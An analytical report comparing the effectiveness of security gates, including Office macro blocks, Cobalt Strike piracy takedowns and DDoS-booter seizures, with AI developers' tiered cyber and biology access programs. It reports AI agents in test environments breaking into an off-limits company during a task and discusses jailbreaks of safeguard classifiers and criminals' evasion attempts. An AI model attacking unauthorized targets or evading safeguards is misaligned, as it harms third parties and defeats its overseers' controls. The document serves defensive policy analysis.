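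Whether a gate lasts seems to depend more on how much legitimate use the feature has than on how well the gate works at first. Businesses relied on the App Installer link, so Microsoft reopened it within a year and had to close it again. AutoRun on USB drives had real uses too, and a Microsoft manager told The Register that the company had waited until hardware makers were ready to move to newer technology. A gate may be more likely to last when legitimate users have another way to do the same thing. Websites that used Flash eventually had an alternative, and App Installer's users can download the file, though this is slower.

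Making a gate easy to undo helps the attacker when the person being deceived controls it. AutoRun's update removed automatic execution without adding a bar or button that prompted the user to run the worm. The old macro bar did include such a prompt, and SmartScreen's Continue button has the same weakness. Second-factor authentication is vulnerable in another way, because the victim passes the check correctly but on the attacker's page. Administrators can also undo gates, and the old policies that kept AutoRun on in 2022 suggest that some forget they have done so.

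These three conditions mostly concern the gated feature, but whether total misuse falls depends more on what attackers can use instead. The macro block arrived automatically, left most legitimate use alone and was awkward to undo, yet gangs replaced macros within months because Windows offered so many other ways to run code. AutoRun worms had no equally good replacement. Shortcuts needed a person to click and old flaws needed a computer without updates, so neither let a worm spread as freely as AutoRun, which ran it automatically on hundreds of millions of machines.

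## What changes when the gate is on the attacker's tool?

The macro block changed the victim's computer, so it affected every attacker who sent a macro to an up-to-date copy of Office on Windows. A gate on an AI model changes a tool that the attacker chooses. Someone who gets a refusal from one model can try another, and the victim's computer is as vulnerable as before. This is the main weakness of the macro comparison. Comparisons with AutoRun, App Installer, browser plug-ins and second factors have the same weakness, because in each case the vendor changed something on the victim's side.

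Suppose a block reaches 90% of victims' computers. Attackers can still use the blocked technique against the other 10%. If instead nine out of ten suppliers of an attack tool gate it, attackers can get the tool from the tenth and use it against everyone. The nine gates still offer some protection if the tenth supplier's version is much worse. A gate on the tool, if it holds, also protects people who never install updates, whom the macro block never reached.

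Restrictions on attackers' own tools are therefore a closer precedent for AI. Two well-documented examples are the campaign against pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a hacking toolkit, and police takedowns of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks.

### How criminals got hold of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is commercial software that security specialists use to test a company's defences. After breaking in, they use it to control the infected computers from a server and imitate what a real intruder would do next. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) explains that its maker, Fortra, vets buyers, who must also follow usage restrictions and export controls.

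Criminals got around the vetting by stealing and altering older versions. After hackers used the tool against Vietnamese human rights defenders, the company replied that it vetted every legitimate buyer, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Cobalt Strike response to use of its technology* (2021). That may well have been true, but any number of people who would have failed the check can use a single stolen copy.

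By 2023 pirated copies were widespread. Microsoft linked the ransomware that criminals spread with them to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries. It also saw hackers working for Russian, Chinese, Vietnamese and Iranian interests use them. A later Microsoft article says that criminals had used pirated copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years. None of these figures measures how much harm the leak added, because the same gangs might have carried out their attacks with another tool.

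### The campaign against pirated copies

Fortra changed newer versions to defeat the methods criminals had used to crack the old ones, but it couldn't change the copies criminals already had. It therefore worked with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organizations use to share security information, to target the control servers, which infected computers must reach over the internet. On March 31, 2023, a US court allowed the three to disrupt the servers. They could then notify internet providers, who helped take the servers offline. Microsoft said at the time that it expected the criminals to try to come back.

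Operation Morpheus, a week of police action in June 2024, targeted 690 instances of malicious Cobalt Strike software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries, according to Britain's National Crime Agency, which led it. By the end of the week, 593 of the instances, or 86%, were offline.

Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike*, published in March 2025, reports the best-known result, an 80% drop over two years in the number of unauthorized copies of Cobalt Strike seen in the wild. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains. The average time between finding a pirated copy and taking it down was under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide.

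Fortra doesn't give the underlying counts or explain how it looked for copies, and it has an obvious interest in reporting a large fall. Other data support a fall but make 80% look high. Spamhaus, which tracks malicious servers, reported 41% less misuse of Cobalt Strike in its *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024), while control servers of all kinds fell by only 6%. Morpheus took place in the last week of that period, so it can't explain much of the fall in misuse.

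Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Fortra's 80% figure. More than half of the control servers it found for security-testing tools still belonged to Cobalt Strike in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. The report describes the drop in Cobalt Strike detections as slight and attributes part of the lower share to Recorded Future tracking more tools. If nothing else had changed, Cobalt Strike would have needed a starting share above 83% to lose 80% of its servers and still have more than half of the total. Legitimate testers' servers may account for some of the gap, since those would have stayed online while the pirated ones disappeared. Unauthorized use probably fell a good deal, but nobody outside Fortra has confirmed the 80% figure.

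### The move to Sliver, Brute Ratel and Havoc

Attackers had other tools, many of them free. Sliver and Havoc are frameworks for the same kind of testing, and anyone can download them without passing a check. Brute Ratel is commercial and closed-source, but copies of it also leaked and circulated on criminal forums.

The move to Sliver started before the campaign against Cobalt Strike. Microsoft's *Looking for the Sliver lining* (2022) reports that attackers, including a prolific ransomware group, had been adopting it since December 2020. SC Media's *Sliver C2 framework adoption on the rise* attributes the move to better defences against Cobalt Strike. Once security products could recognize Cobalt Strike, a less familiar tool became more attractive. The campaign therefore doesn't account for all of Sliver's later growth.

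Spamhaus's half-yearly counts show what happened afterwards. The totals include many kinds of malware, so testing tools are only part of them.

| Period | Control servers of all kinds | Change from previous half-year | What Spamhaus reported about testing tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | – | −6% | Cobalt Strike misuse down 41% |
| January–June 2025 | 17,258 | +26% | Cobalt Strike still common; big increases in Sliver, Havoc and DeimosC2 |
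| July–December 2025 | 21,425 | +24% | – |
| January–June 2026 | 14,952 | −30% | Sliver up 58%, overtaking Cobalt Strike |

Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026) thus has a free tool in first place three years after the court order. The ranking is less settled than it looks, since Sliver lost fifth place to a tool called RedGuard in Recorded Future's data for 2025. A single operator can also distort such counts. Censys' *Recap of a Suspicious Surge in Cobalt Strike* describes a sharp, brief jump in Cobalt Strike servers in December 2025, on networks that one little-known organization had newly acquired. If Spamhaus counted those servers, they made the fall in early 2026 look bigger.

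These counts are too incomplete to give a displacement ratio, but they show that attackers had other tools to turn to. Recorded Future found Havoc among the tools behind most of the incidents it saw in the United States in 2025, and Brute Ratel among the three most common in Hong Kong.

Perhaps more surprisingly, many attackers stayed with Cobalt Strike. Metasploit, a well-known testing framework, is free and open-source, yet it accounted for little more than 10% of the servers in Recorded Future's data, far behind Cobalt Strike. Recorded Future attributes Cobalt Strike's lasting popularity to its ease of use, its range of functions, attackers' familiarity with it, and source code that leaked long ago. Attackers don't automatically switch to a free substitute, and will go to some trouble for a stolen tool they prefer. A gate can therefore be a real obstacle as long as the better tools stay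 behind it, but people will keep trying to steal those tools.

### Police takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks from a few dollars a month. Many customers are young, with little technical skill, and use booters to knock opponents out of online games or disrupt exams at school. A booter is more like a hosted AI model than Cobalt Strike is, because the customer never holds a copy of the tool. But police gate a booter by seizing an illegal business, and its operator resists, whereas an AI developer gates its own product.

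*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, including researchers at Cambridge, evaluates these takedowns with better data than exist for Cobalt Strike. The researchers used records from honeypots, decoy machines that pose as the badly configured servers booters use to magnify their traffic. When a booter tries to use a decoy, the decoy logs the victim's address. They also collected the running attack totals that booters publish to attract customers.

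They fitted a regression to the weekly number of attacks, allowing for the season and for the rising trend. In a simplified form the model is:

ln(expected attacks) = trend + season + b × intervention

The intervention term is 1 in the weeks affected by a police action and 0 otherwise, so the action multiplies the expected number of attacks by e^b. For the FBI's December 2018 operation, which led to three arrests and the seizure of 15 domains, b was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were 32% lower for ten weeks than the model would otherwise predict. When the hacking site HackForums closed its booter marketplace in October 2016, attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks.

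The method makes effects somewhat easy to find, because the team looked for periods when attacks dropped well below the level the model predicted and then found that these lined up with police actions and court cases, instead of fixing every date in advance. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) studied the same FBI operation through traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. One seized booter had a spare domain ready, and APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) notes that this domain was among the world's million most popular websites three days later.

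### A larger takedown and a six-week effect

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing 49 domains belonging to 48 booters. About half of the booters then operating went offline. In a second wave in May 2023, police seized 13 more domains. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using four sets of attack data. Police redirected visitors from the seized sites to a page that the researchers hosted.

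The table shows what happened after the first wave. UDP and TCP are two ways of sending data over the internet, and booters are commonly associated with UDP attacks. The last column gives the study's regression coefficients as percentages, converted with e^b as before.

| Data | Weekly attacks before and after | Fall after allowing for season and trend |
|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch (Cambridge's decoys, UDP) | 45,000 to 25,000 | 39% |
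| AmpPot (another set of decoys, UDP) | 80,000 to 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout (alerts from a security company's customers, UDP) | 100,000 to 70,000 | 16% |
| Netscout (the same, TCP) | 300,000 to 240,000 | 1%, not statistically significant |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues put the overall fall in attacks at 20–40%. The individual estimates are imprecise, and for Hopscotch the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 62%. Attacks also often decline around Christmas, so the researchers treat the measured drop as an upper limit on the takedown's effect. But the UDP and self-reported data all moved in the same direction, and TCP attacks, which are less closely tied to booters, barely changed in the model.

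The effect lasted about six weeks at most. In Hopscotch's data, attacks then rose above their earlier level. The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the datasets. The 2025 study reports that the market took about six weeks to recover in 2018, while the earlier paper reported ten, so the exact length of these effects is uncertain even among researchers who worked on both papers.

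Just over half of the booters seized in the first wave returned, with a median delay of 19 hours, and all 11 seized in the second wave returned, with a median delay of 42 hours. The replacement sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals had, but within weeks there were as many attacks worldwide as before. By then the displacement ratio was roughly 1, assuming that the takedown caused the growth elsewhere.

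Different services gained from the two operations. After the FBI's 2018 action, one surviving booter ended up with about 60% of the market. The two largest booters in 2022, which accounted for over half of self-reported attacks, survived that year's operation and stayed about the same size. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, attributes the recovery to various smaller services. New booters were easy to start because the source code of many booters had leaked years earlier, and some booters resell another's capacity.

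### Who gives up and who switches

The booter customers look less determined than the gangs that used Cobalt Strike. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a proxy that hid the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, a network for anonymous browsing. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of one large service's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Some of the others may have gone to a competitor, but having to switch payment methods was evidently a serious obstacle.

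Warnings seem to have worked on them as well. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google advertisements telling people in the UK who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while the advertisements ran, then began growing again after they ended. Attacks on American targets kept rising during the campaign, and that comparison makes this decent evidence.

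An AI gate has the best chance of stopping these casual users. They resemble Check Point's penny-pinching spammer, and a refusal, an identity check or a fee may be enough to stop many of them. But a substitute that needs no more skill than the original can undo a gate's effect within weeks. In the booter data, total attacks recovered even though many customers were unskilled, because new services appeared that were just as easy to use.

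Fortra's vetting controlled who could buy Cobalt Strike, but it stopped few of the skilled attackers who wanted the tool, because they got stolen copies from each other. Nobody knows how many criminals failed the checks and gave up, so it would be wrong to call the vetting useless.

### Hosted models and installed software

AI models differ from both precedents, and much depends on whether a model runs on its developer's servers or on the user's own computer.

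| Tool | Can the gatekeeper change versions already in use? | Can it see misuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Office macros | Yes, through updates that take months | Partly, through security products |
| Pirated Cobalt Strike | No | Only by finding control servers |
| Booters | Police can seize a site, but its operator can open another | Through decoys and booters' own totals |
| Hosted AI model | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, on its own service |
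| Open-weight AI model | No | Not when people run it themselves |

Central control is the hosted model's biggest advantage. Microsoft needed months to get the macro block to all its customers, and Fortra could never change the stolen copies. A developer that finds a new jailbreak can add a classifier that applies to every user's next request. The developer doesn't have to wait for users to install anything or give attackers any notice. If the classifier blocks too much legitimate work, the developer can loosen it just as quickly. The hosted equivalent of a pirated copy is a stolen account, which the developer can cancel.

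A provider can also see how people use its model. It can connect requests that look harmless individually, notice someone probing the safeguards, and close the account. Researchers studying booters had to set up decoys to get a partial view of similar activity. But the provider sees only its own service, so it can't measure displacement. When a user stops sending requests, it can't tell from its records whether they gave up on crime or moved to a competitor.

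This control disappears once outsiders have a copy of a model's weights. The developer can't recall them, whether it published them or someone stole them. Pirated Cobalt Strike needed a control server, and police found 690 of those and got most of them switched off in a week. A person who uses a model at home to write malicious code needs no such server. Police could ask hosting companies to remove public copies of the model, but private copies would keep working.

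The other weakness is that the skills needed for attacks are hard to separate from the skills needed for programming. Fortra can turn away a suspicious buyer without inconveniencing ordinary programmers, and closing a booter harms almost no legitimate user. An AI developer can't avoid the dual-use problem, because it can hardly remove the skills an attacker wants and still sell a coding assistant. Attackers also have more substitutes for the same reason. Someone who lost Cobalt Strike needed another hacking framework, but someone refused by an AI model may only need another model that writes good code.

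## How do AI developers gate dangerous capabilities?

A developer that hosts its own model can run it with different safeguards for different people. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were doing this for cybersecurity, and Google had given selected defenders early access to some of its models.

### What happens to a risky request

AI developers train a model to decline some requests. They also run separate classifiers that can block an answer the model would have given.

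OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) helps to separate the effect of filters from the effect of training a model to refuse. OpenAI tested its models on advanced hacking requests, such as getting around a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model at the time, completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with the filters for cybersecurity requests switched off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

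So the trained refusals stopped nearly all of these requests without any filter. The filters could still be useful, since they may have caught most of the same requests. They matter most when a jailbreak gets past the trained refusals, and OpenAI doesn't mention using any jailbreaks in this test.

According to Anthropic, Fable's classifiers screen for attempted jailbreaks as well as misuse. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds such a classifier. Staff write rules about what to allow and what to block, then use them to develop training data for the classifier. They include a safety margin, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are very probably harmless.

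In June 2026, Anthropic tested Fable 5 on hacking tasks with the classifiers on. The model made no progress, but the test didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards. Outside testers tried to evade them for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would work on almost any request. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic doubts that anyone can rule out such jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can notice them before people use them widely.

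Developers differ in what they show users after blocking a request. OpenAI's filter may replace the answer with a notice that it has flagged the chat for possible cybersecurity risk. The notice suggests rephrasing the request and links to the application for verified access. If the model itself declines, it usually offers a safer alternative. Microsoft's macro bar also included a link, but it led to instructions that anyone could follow, whereas an attacker who follows OpenAI's link must still persuade the company to grant access.

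Anthropic hands the request to a weaker model and tells the user. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at Fable's launch, and by August 2026 biology requests went to Opus 5. The user still gets a reply and loses only what the stronger model would have added. In effect, Anthropic supplies the substitute itself and chooses one less useful to an attacker.

Handing a request to a second model is safe only while that model is weaker or has safeguards of its own. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that, on one of the company's hacking tests, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% without safeguards and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. The cheaper Opus line had caught up with Mythos, which only vetted users could access, and Anthropic now restricts cybersecurity work on Opus as well.

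### One flaw at three levels of access

OpenAI's May 2026 example of a published software flaw has two linked requests. The first asks for a working demonstration of the flaw. By default, the model won't write one, but it will for a verified defender. OpenAI also shows the response the defender gets, which includes a deliberately vulnerable server for testing the attack.

The second request is to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses this even for a verified defender, and offers to help check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the version for specialists, builds a tool to attack the site and reports that it has used the tool to break into a test server.

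The second request didn't show who owned the website or whether the user had permission to attack it, so OpenAI has to rely on what it knows about the customer. This check also matters in an example from August 2026, in which a user asks for a tool that reads a browser's stored cookies on a Mac without the usual permission prompt. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplies it, while the previous cyber model and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol decline. Infostealers copy browser data in much the same way, but a professional tester might want to show a client what a thief could do.

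### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI began checking users in February 2026 with a pilot of Trusted Access, described in its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added higher levels of verification, and users at the top level could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Trusted Access later became the rules for Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity project that OpenAI launched in June, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

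Since August 2026 Daybreak has had two tiers, and both individuals and organizations can apply for them:

- Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general-purpose models without the usual cybersecurity filters. The models' trained refusals remain.
- Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI trains for security work, including finding unknown flaws and writing exploits.

OpenAI originally withheld the cyber models mainly because they were more willing to help. In May it said that GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't meant to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to also be better at some hacking tasks, though GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on others. GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, is stronger still. Riley (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI rates it Critical, the highest level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. Only a select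 group of Daybreak Red customers could use it at first, and OpenAI planned to open it to the whole tier within weeks.

The general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra has the same Critical rating. OpenAI delayed the model's release in August after it showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI launched it in September and in November was still extending early access to more defenders through Daybreak Blue.

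Checking the customer doesn't stop the model itself from attacking the wrong target. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task OpenAI had given them. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets that a researcher has authorized. To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult task in an environment with easily hacked services that were off limits. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of those services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber never did. The test did not cover customers who authorize an illegal target.

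### Anthropic's path from Mythos Preview to open applications

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On April 7, it launched *Project Glasswing* (2026) to let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, used the model for their own defensive work, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software also had access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits to help participants find flaws before attackers had similar models, and the participants found many.

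On June 2, Anthropic announced that it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. According to the announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), most partners have code so widely used that a major attack on it could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed safeguards good enough for a general release.

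Fable 5 came out a week later. Anthropic had described the problem as making safeguards both strong and precise, and it released Fable by giving up much of the precision. Fable's classifiers diverted almost all biology requests and a wide range of cybersecurity work, and Anthropic planned to narrow them later. Apart from a suspension that June, Fable and its successors have been open to the public since.

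Anthropic kept the pairing of Fable and Mythos in later versions, including the two it introduced in *Made with Fable 5.1*. The two should perform identically where the safeguards don't intervene. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the small gap to tasks that Fable's safeguards blocked. Anthropic can also lift the safeguards one subject at a time, so a security team that gets Mythos with looser cybersecurity safeguards still has the biology safeguards.

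On October 6, 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an older scheme that had loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that Glasswing's members would move into the top tier of the combined program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

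| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests and writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

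No tier allows extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

Applicants for Red Team Access must show that attacking systems is their job. A testing firm can show a recognized accreditation or public credit for a flaw it found. A small firm with neither needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services, and recent proof of work for a client. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

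Defense Access is much easier to get. An independent researcher with a paid personal plan can apply by proving their identity, describing their security work and accepting the terms. In April Anthropic wouldn't sell Mythos Preview to the public, but within eight months a verified individual could use a stronger model from the same family. Exploit development still requires a higher tier.

Anthropic can also turn down applicants whose identity it has confirmed. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* lists several reasons for refusal, including the risk that a government could compel an organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Fortra had similar power over one tool, Cobalt Strike, because it vetted buyers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*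 (2026) pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities.

### Access to results only

A developer can also let people benefit from a model without letting them use it directly. Claude Security, an Anthropic product for large organizations, has used Mythos for its scans since August 2026. A customer chooses some of its own code, Mythos looks for flaws, and the product returns a list of them with severity ratings and suggested repairs. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the customer cannot prompt Mythos at any point. The customer makes the repairs with whichever Claude models it already has, and a person must approve each repair.

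Anthropic reasons that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a user can then try to steer the model towards something harmful. A customer who receives only a patch can't ask for an exploit instead. This reduces the risk, but the results could still help an attacker. A dishonest customer could download open-source code that other people rely on and try to have it scanned for weaknesses, although they would still need another way to write the attack.

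Other companies can offer Mythos's results too, if Anthropic approves each service:

- In a managed service, a security firm's staff use the model for a client, who receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- In what Anthropic calls a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic was not reviewing applications for these in early October and had started doing so by December.
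- Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that would let customers prompt the model.

OpenAI's general rules for Trusted Access forbid customers from reselling their access or building it into anything for outsiders. Approved partners are an exception and can put OpenAI's cyber models into their own products and services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* names Accenture, IBM and KPMG among these partners.

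### Biology

Biology safeguards have the same dual-use problem as cybersecurity ones. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone asking how to isolate those parts might be developing a medicine or a poison.

Anthropic made Fable's biology safeguards broad partly because the model did well in tests. One task was to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful in gene therapy, where doctors use harmless viruses to carry genes into cells, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models on the task, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for it.

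In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which cut biology-related hand-overs by about 85% in its own tests. Fable could then answer most everyday health questions and help doctors with clinical work. It still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use it for their research.

Anthropic set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The company worked with the US government on this access and had enrolled the first participants by the time it published *Expanding support for scientists*.

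### Google, and companies that publish model weights

Google's gates mainly control who gets a model first. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies, early access to advanced models so they can strengthen their defences before new threats arrive. According to Riley, Google also gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first when it launched the model in September 2026.

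Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing software flaws, has a stricter gate. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) reserved it for governments and trusted partners, who use it through Google's CodeMender tool. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published neither its criteria for choosing partners nor a date for general release. Anthropic lists the evidence it accepts, so a rejected firm can at least see what it was missing.

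Microsoft sells Claude models through its cloud service, Foundry, but customers there still apply to Anthropic's program for looser cybersecurity safeguards. A reseller's system can limit what Anthropic offers. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet let people review requests flagged by automated monitoring. Anthropic normally requires such reviews, so it has kept most Bedrock customers out of the program.

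Microsoft, Meta and xAI have each published the weights of some of their models, such as Phi, Llama and Grok-1. They cannot enforce any of the gates described above on those models, though they can still gate the models they host.

### What verified users agree to

Both Anthropic and OpenAI start by checking identity. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI also requires applicants to make legal attestations about their work.

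Most of the other conditions are meant to stop someone else from using an approved account. A stolen account would give a criminal the looser safeguards without vetting. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that won't work on a fake sign-in page. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant login for its two higher tiers and will extend this to Defense Access on December 15. On the same date, Defense Access will ban long-lived API keys, the passwords programs use to connect to a model. Until then, organizations with Defense Access have to replace their keys at least every seven days.

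For Red Team Access, an organization also has to run background checks, use company-controlled devices and restrict outgoing network traffic. By default, OpenAI accepts requests from programs to GPT-6 Cyber only if they come from networks it has approved. If an organization exceeds the user limit for one of Anthropic's higher tiers, all its workspaces lose the looser safeguards until it is back within the limit.

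Anthropic doesn't appear to inspect all of this itself. In its instructions, it asks organizations to attest that the controls are in place, so a careless company could promise more than it does. The identity check is also limited because it only establishes who the applicant is, and an employee with a clean record can still misuse or sell the access later.

Developers therefore keep records as well. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including traffic from business customers, so that it could spot new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. It still requires this for Mythos by default, though some customers with an existing exemption can avoid it. Anthropic is also developing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. By default, OpenAI doesn't let Trusted Access users opt out of retention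 either.

### Where the gates stand on the ladder

Nearly all of the main gates belong on the verified-access rung, but they vary widely in how hard they are to get through.

| Place on the ladder | Gate | Developer | Who gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default block that a user can undo | Automatic review of risky actions by the coding agent Codex | OpenAI | Users who choose full-access mode |
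| Block that only an administrator can undo | Assigning approved access to employees | Anthropic | Employees whose administrator turns it on |
| Verified access, easier to get | Defense Access | Anthropic | Individuals and organizations that do security work |
| Verified access, easier to get | Daybreak Blue | OpenAI | Approved individuals and organizations |
| Verified access, harder to get | Red Team and Specialized Access | Anthropic | Organizations with proof of their work |
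| Verified access, harder to get | GPT-6 Cyber in Daybreak Red | OpenAI | A select group of customers at first |
| Verified access, by selection | Fairwind and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google | Governments and trusted partners |
| Verified access, for biology | Life Sciences Verification Program | Anthropic | Life-science professionals |
| Model withheld, results available | Claude Security | Anthropic | Enterprise customers, who see only findings and patches |
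| Complete withholding, or close to it | Astra during its delay in August 2026 | OpenAI | No public users |

Some gates work in combination. When Anthropic approves a large company for Red Team Access, nobody there can use it until an administrator assigns it to particular people. This second gate lets the company limit the looser safeguards to staff who need them.

The ladder ranks gates by who is allowed to open them, not by how hard they are to bypass. Anyone can use Fable, and only its safeguards keep an anonymous user from the abilities of Mythos. With a good enough jailbreak, that user could get some of the abilities a testing firm waits two weeks for, without showing any identification.

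## Do AI gates reduce misuse, or send it to other models?

Nobody seems to have published a before-and-after count of misuse for any AI gate. For macros, Proofpoint could compare campaigns in October 2021 with those in June 2022 and see the use of disk images rise over the same months. For AI, the evidence consists of forum posts, chat logs that attackers exposed by accident, and developers' reports on misuse of their own models. These sources disagree about whether safeguards hinder criminals much.

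### What criminals write on forums

The evidence that safeguards work comes mainly from criminals' complaints. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, published in June 2026, found that criminals still wanted Claude, ChatGPT and Grok for high-quality work, but that tighter safeguards had made these models less reliable for malicious use. One Russian-speaking forum member complained that the censorship of GPT models got stronger with every update and had made them unusable long ago. Many criminals were turning to uncensored open-weight models, which refuse few or no requests. ReliaQuest names Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral as examples. These are weaker than the leading models, but they behave predictably and can run on the criminal's own computer, where no provider can end the session.

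ReliaQuest thinks safeguards are worth having even if they don't stop all misuse, because an attacker who settles for a weaker model does worse work. Supporters of the macro block make the same argument. But the evidence for the shift is modest. ReliaQuest writes in its report that the preference "appears to be shifting", but in its press release (ReliaQuest, 2026) that it "has shifted".

Three months earlier, however, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) had concluded from similar forums that commercial models were still the productive choice, even for people with openly malicious aims. It found a lot of interest in running models locally but little success. Forum members put the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, with 3 to 12 months of training, and admitted that the models made things up. A seller of hacking tools found running a model locally more of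 a burden than a help.

Some of this disagreement may come from which models people had tried. Two of the models Check Point saw forum members installing, WizardLM 33B and OpenHermes 2.5, were already more than two years old. Someone who tried a recent version of Qwen would probably have been happier. The two companies do agree that commercial models' safeguards have become harder to get around. Check Point saw people asking for Claude jailbreaks and being told that the easy public ones had gone, and that new ones were expensive to develop because Anthropic eventually closed the accounts.

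Forum posts are a poor guide to how many people use each model. Someone who gets what they want from ChatGPT has little reason to post about it, and Check Point notes that more capable attackers leave far fewer traces on open forums. Many of those who do post are beginners. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes some people asking for help with basic setup and others dismissing AI or worrying that it would take their work. Sellers of uncensored models also benefit when buyers believe mainstream ones are useless.

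Not all people who investigate attacks see a move away from commercial models either. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, Aaron Walton of the security company Expel said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open-source models take considerable expertise and computing power to run. In the same article, Meredith Burkart of the anti-ransomware company Halcyon described underground markets selling jailbroken versions of the leading models alongside homegrown ones, but neither she nor Walton gave figures.

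### What attackers' chat logs record

Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex log prompts on the user's computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of logs it had recovered from attackers. Like the Conti leak, these logs record what people did when they didn't expect outsiders to see it.

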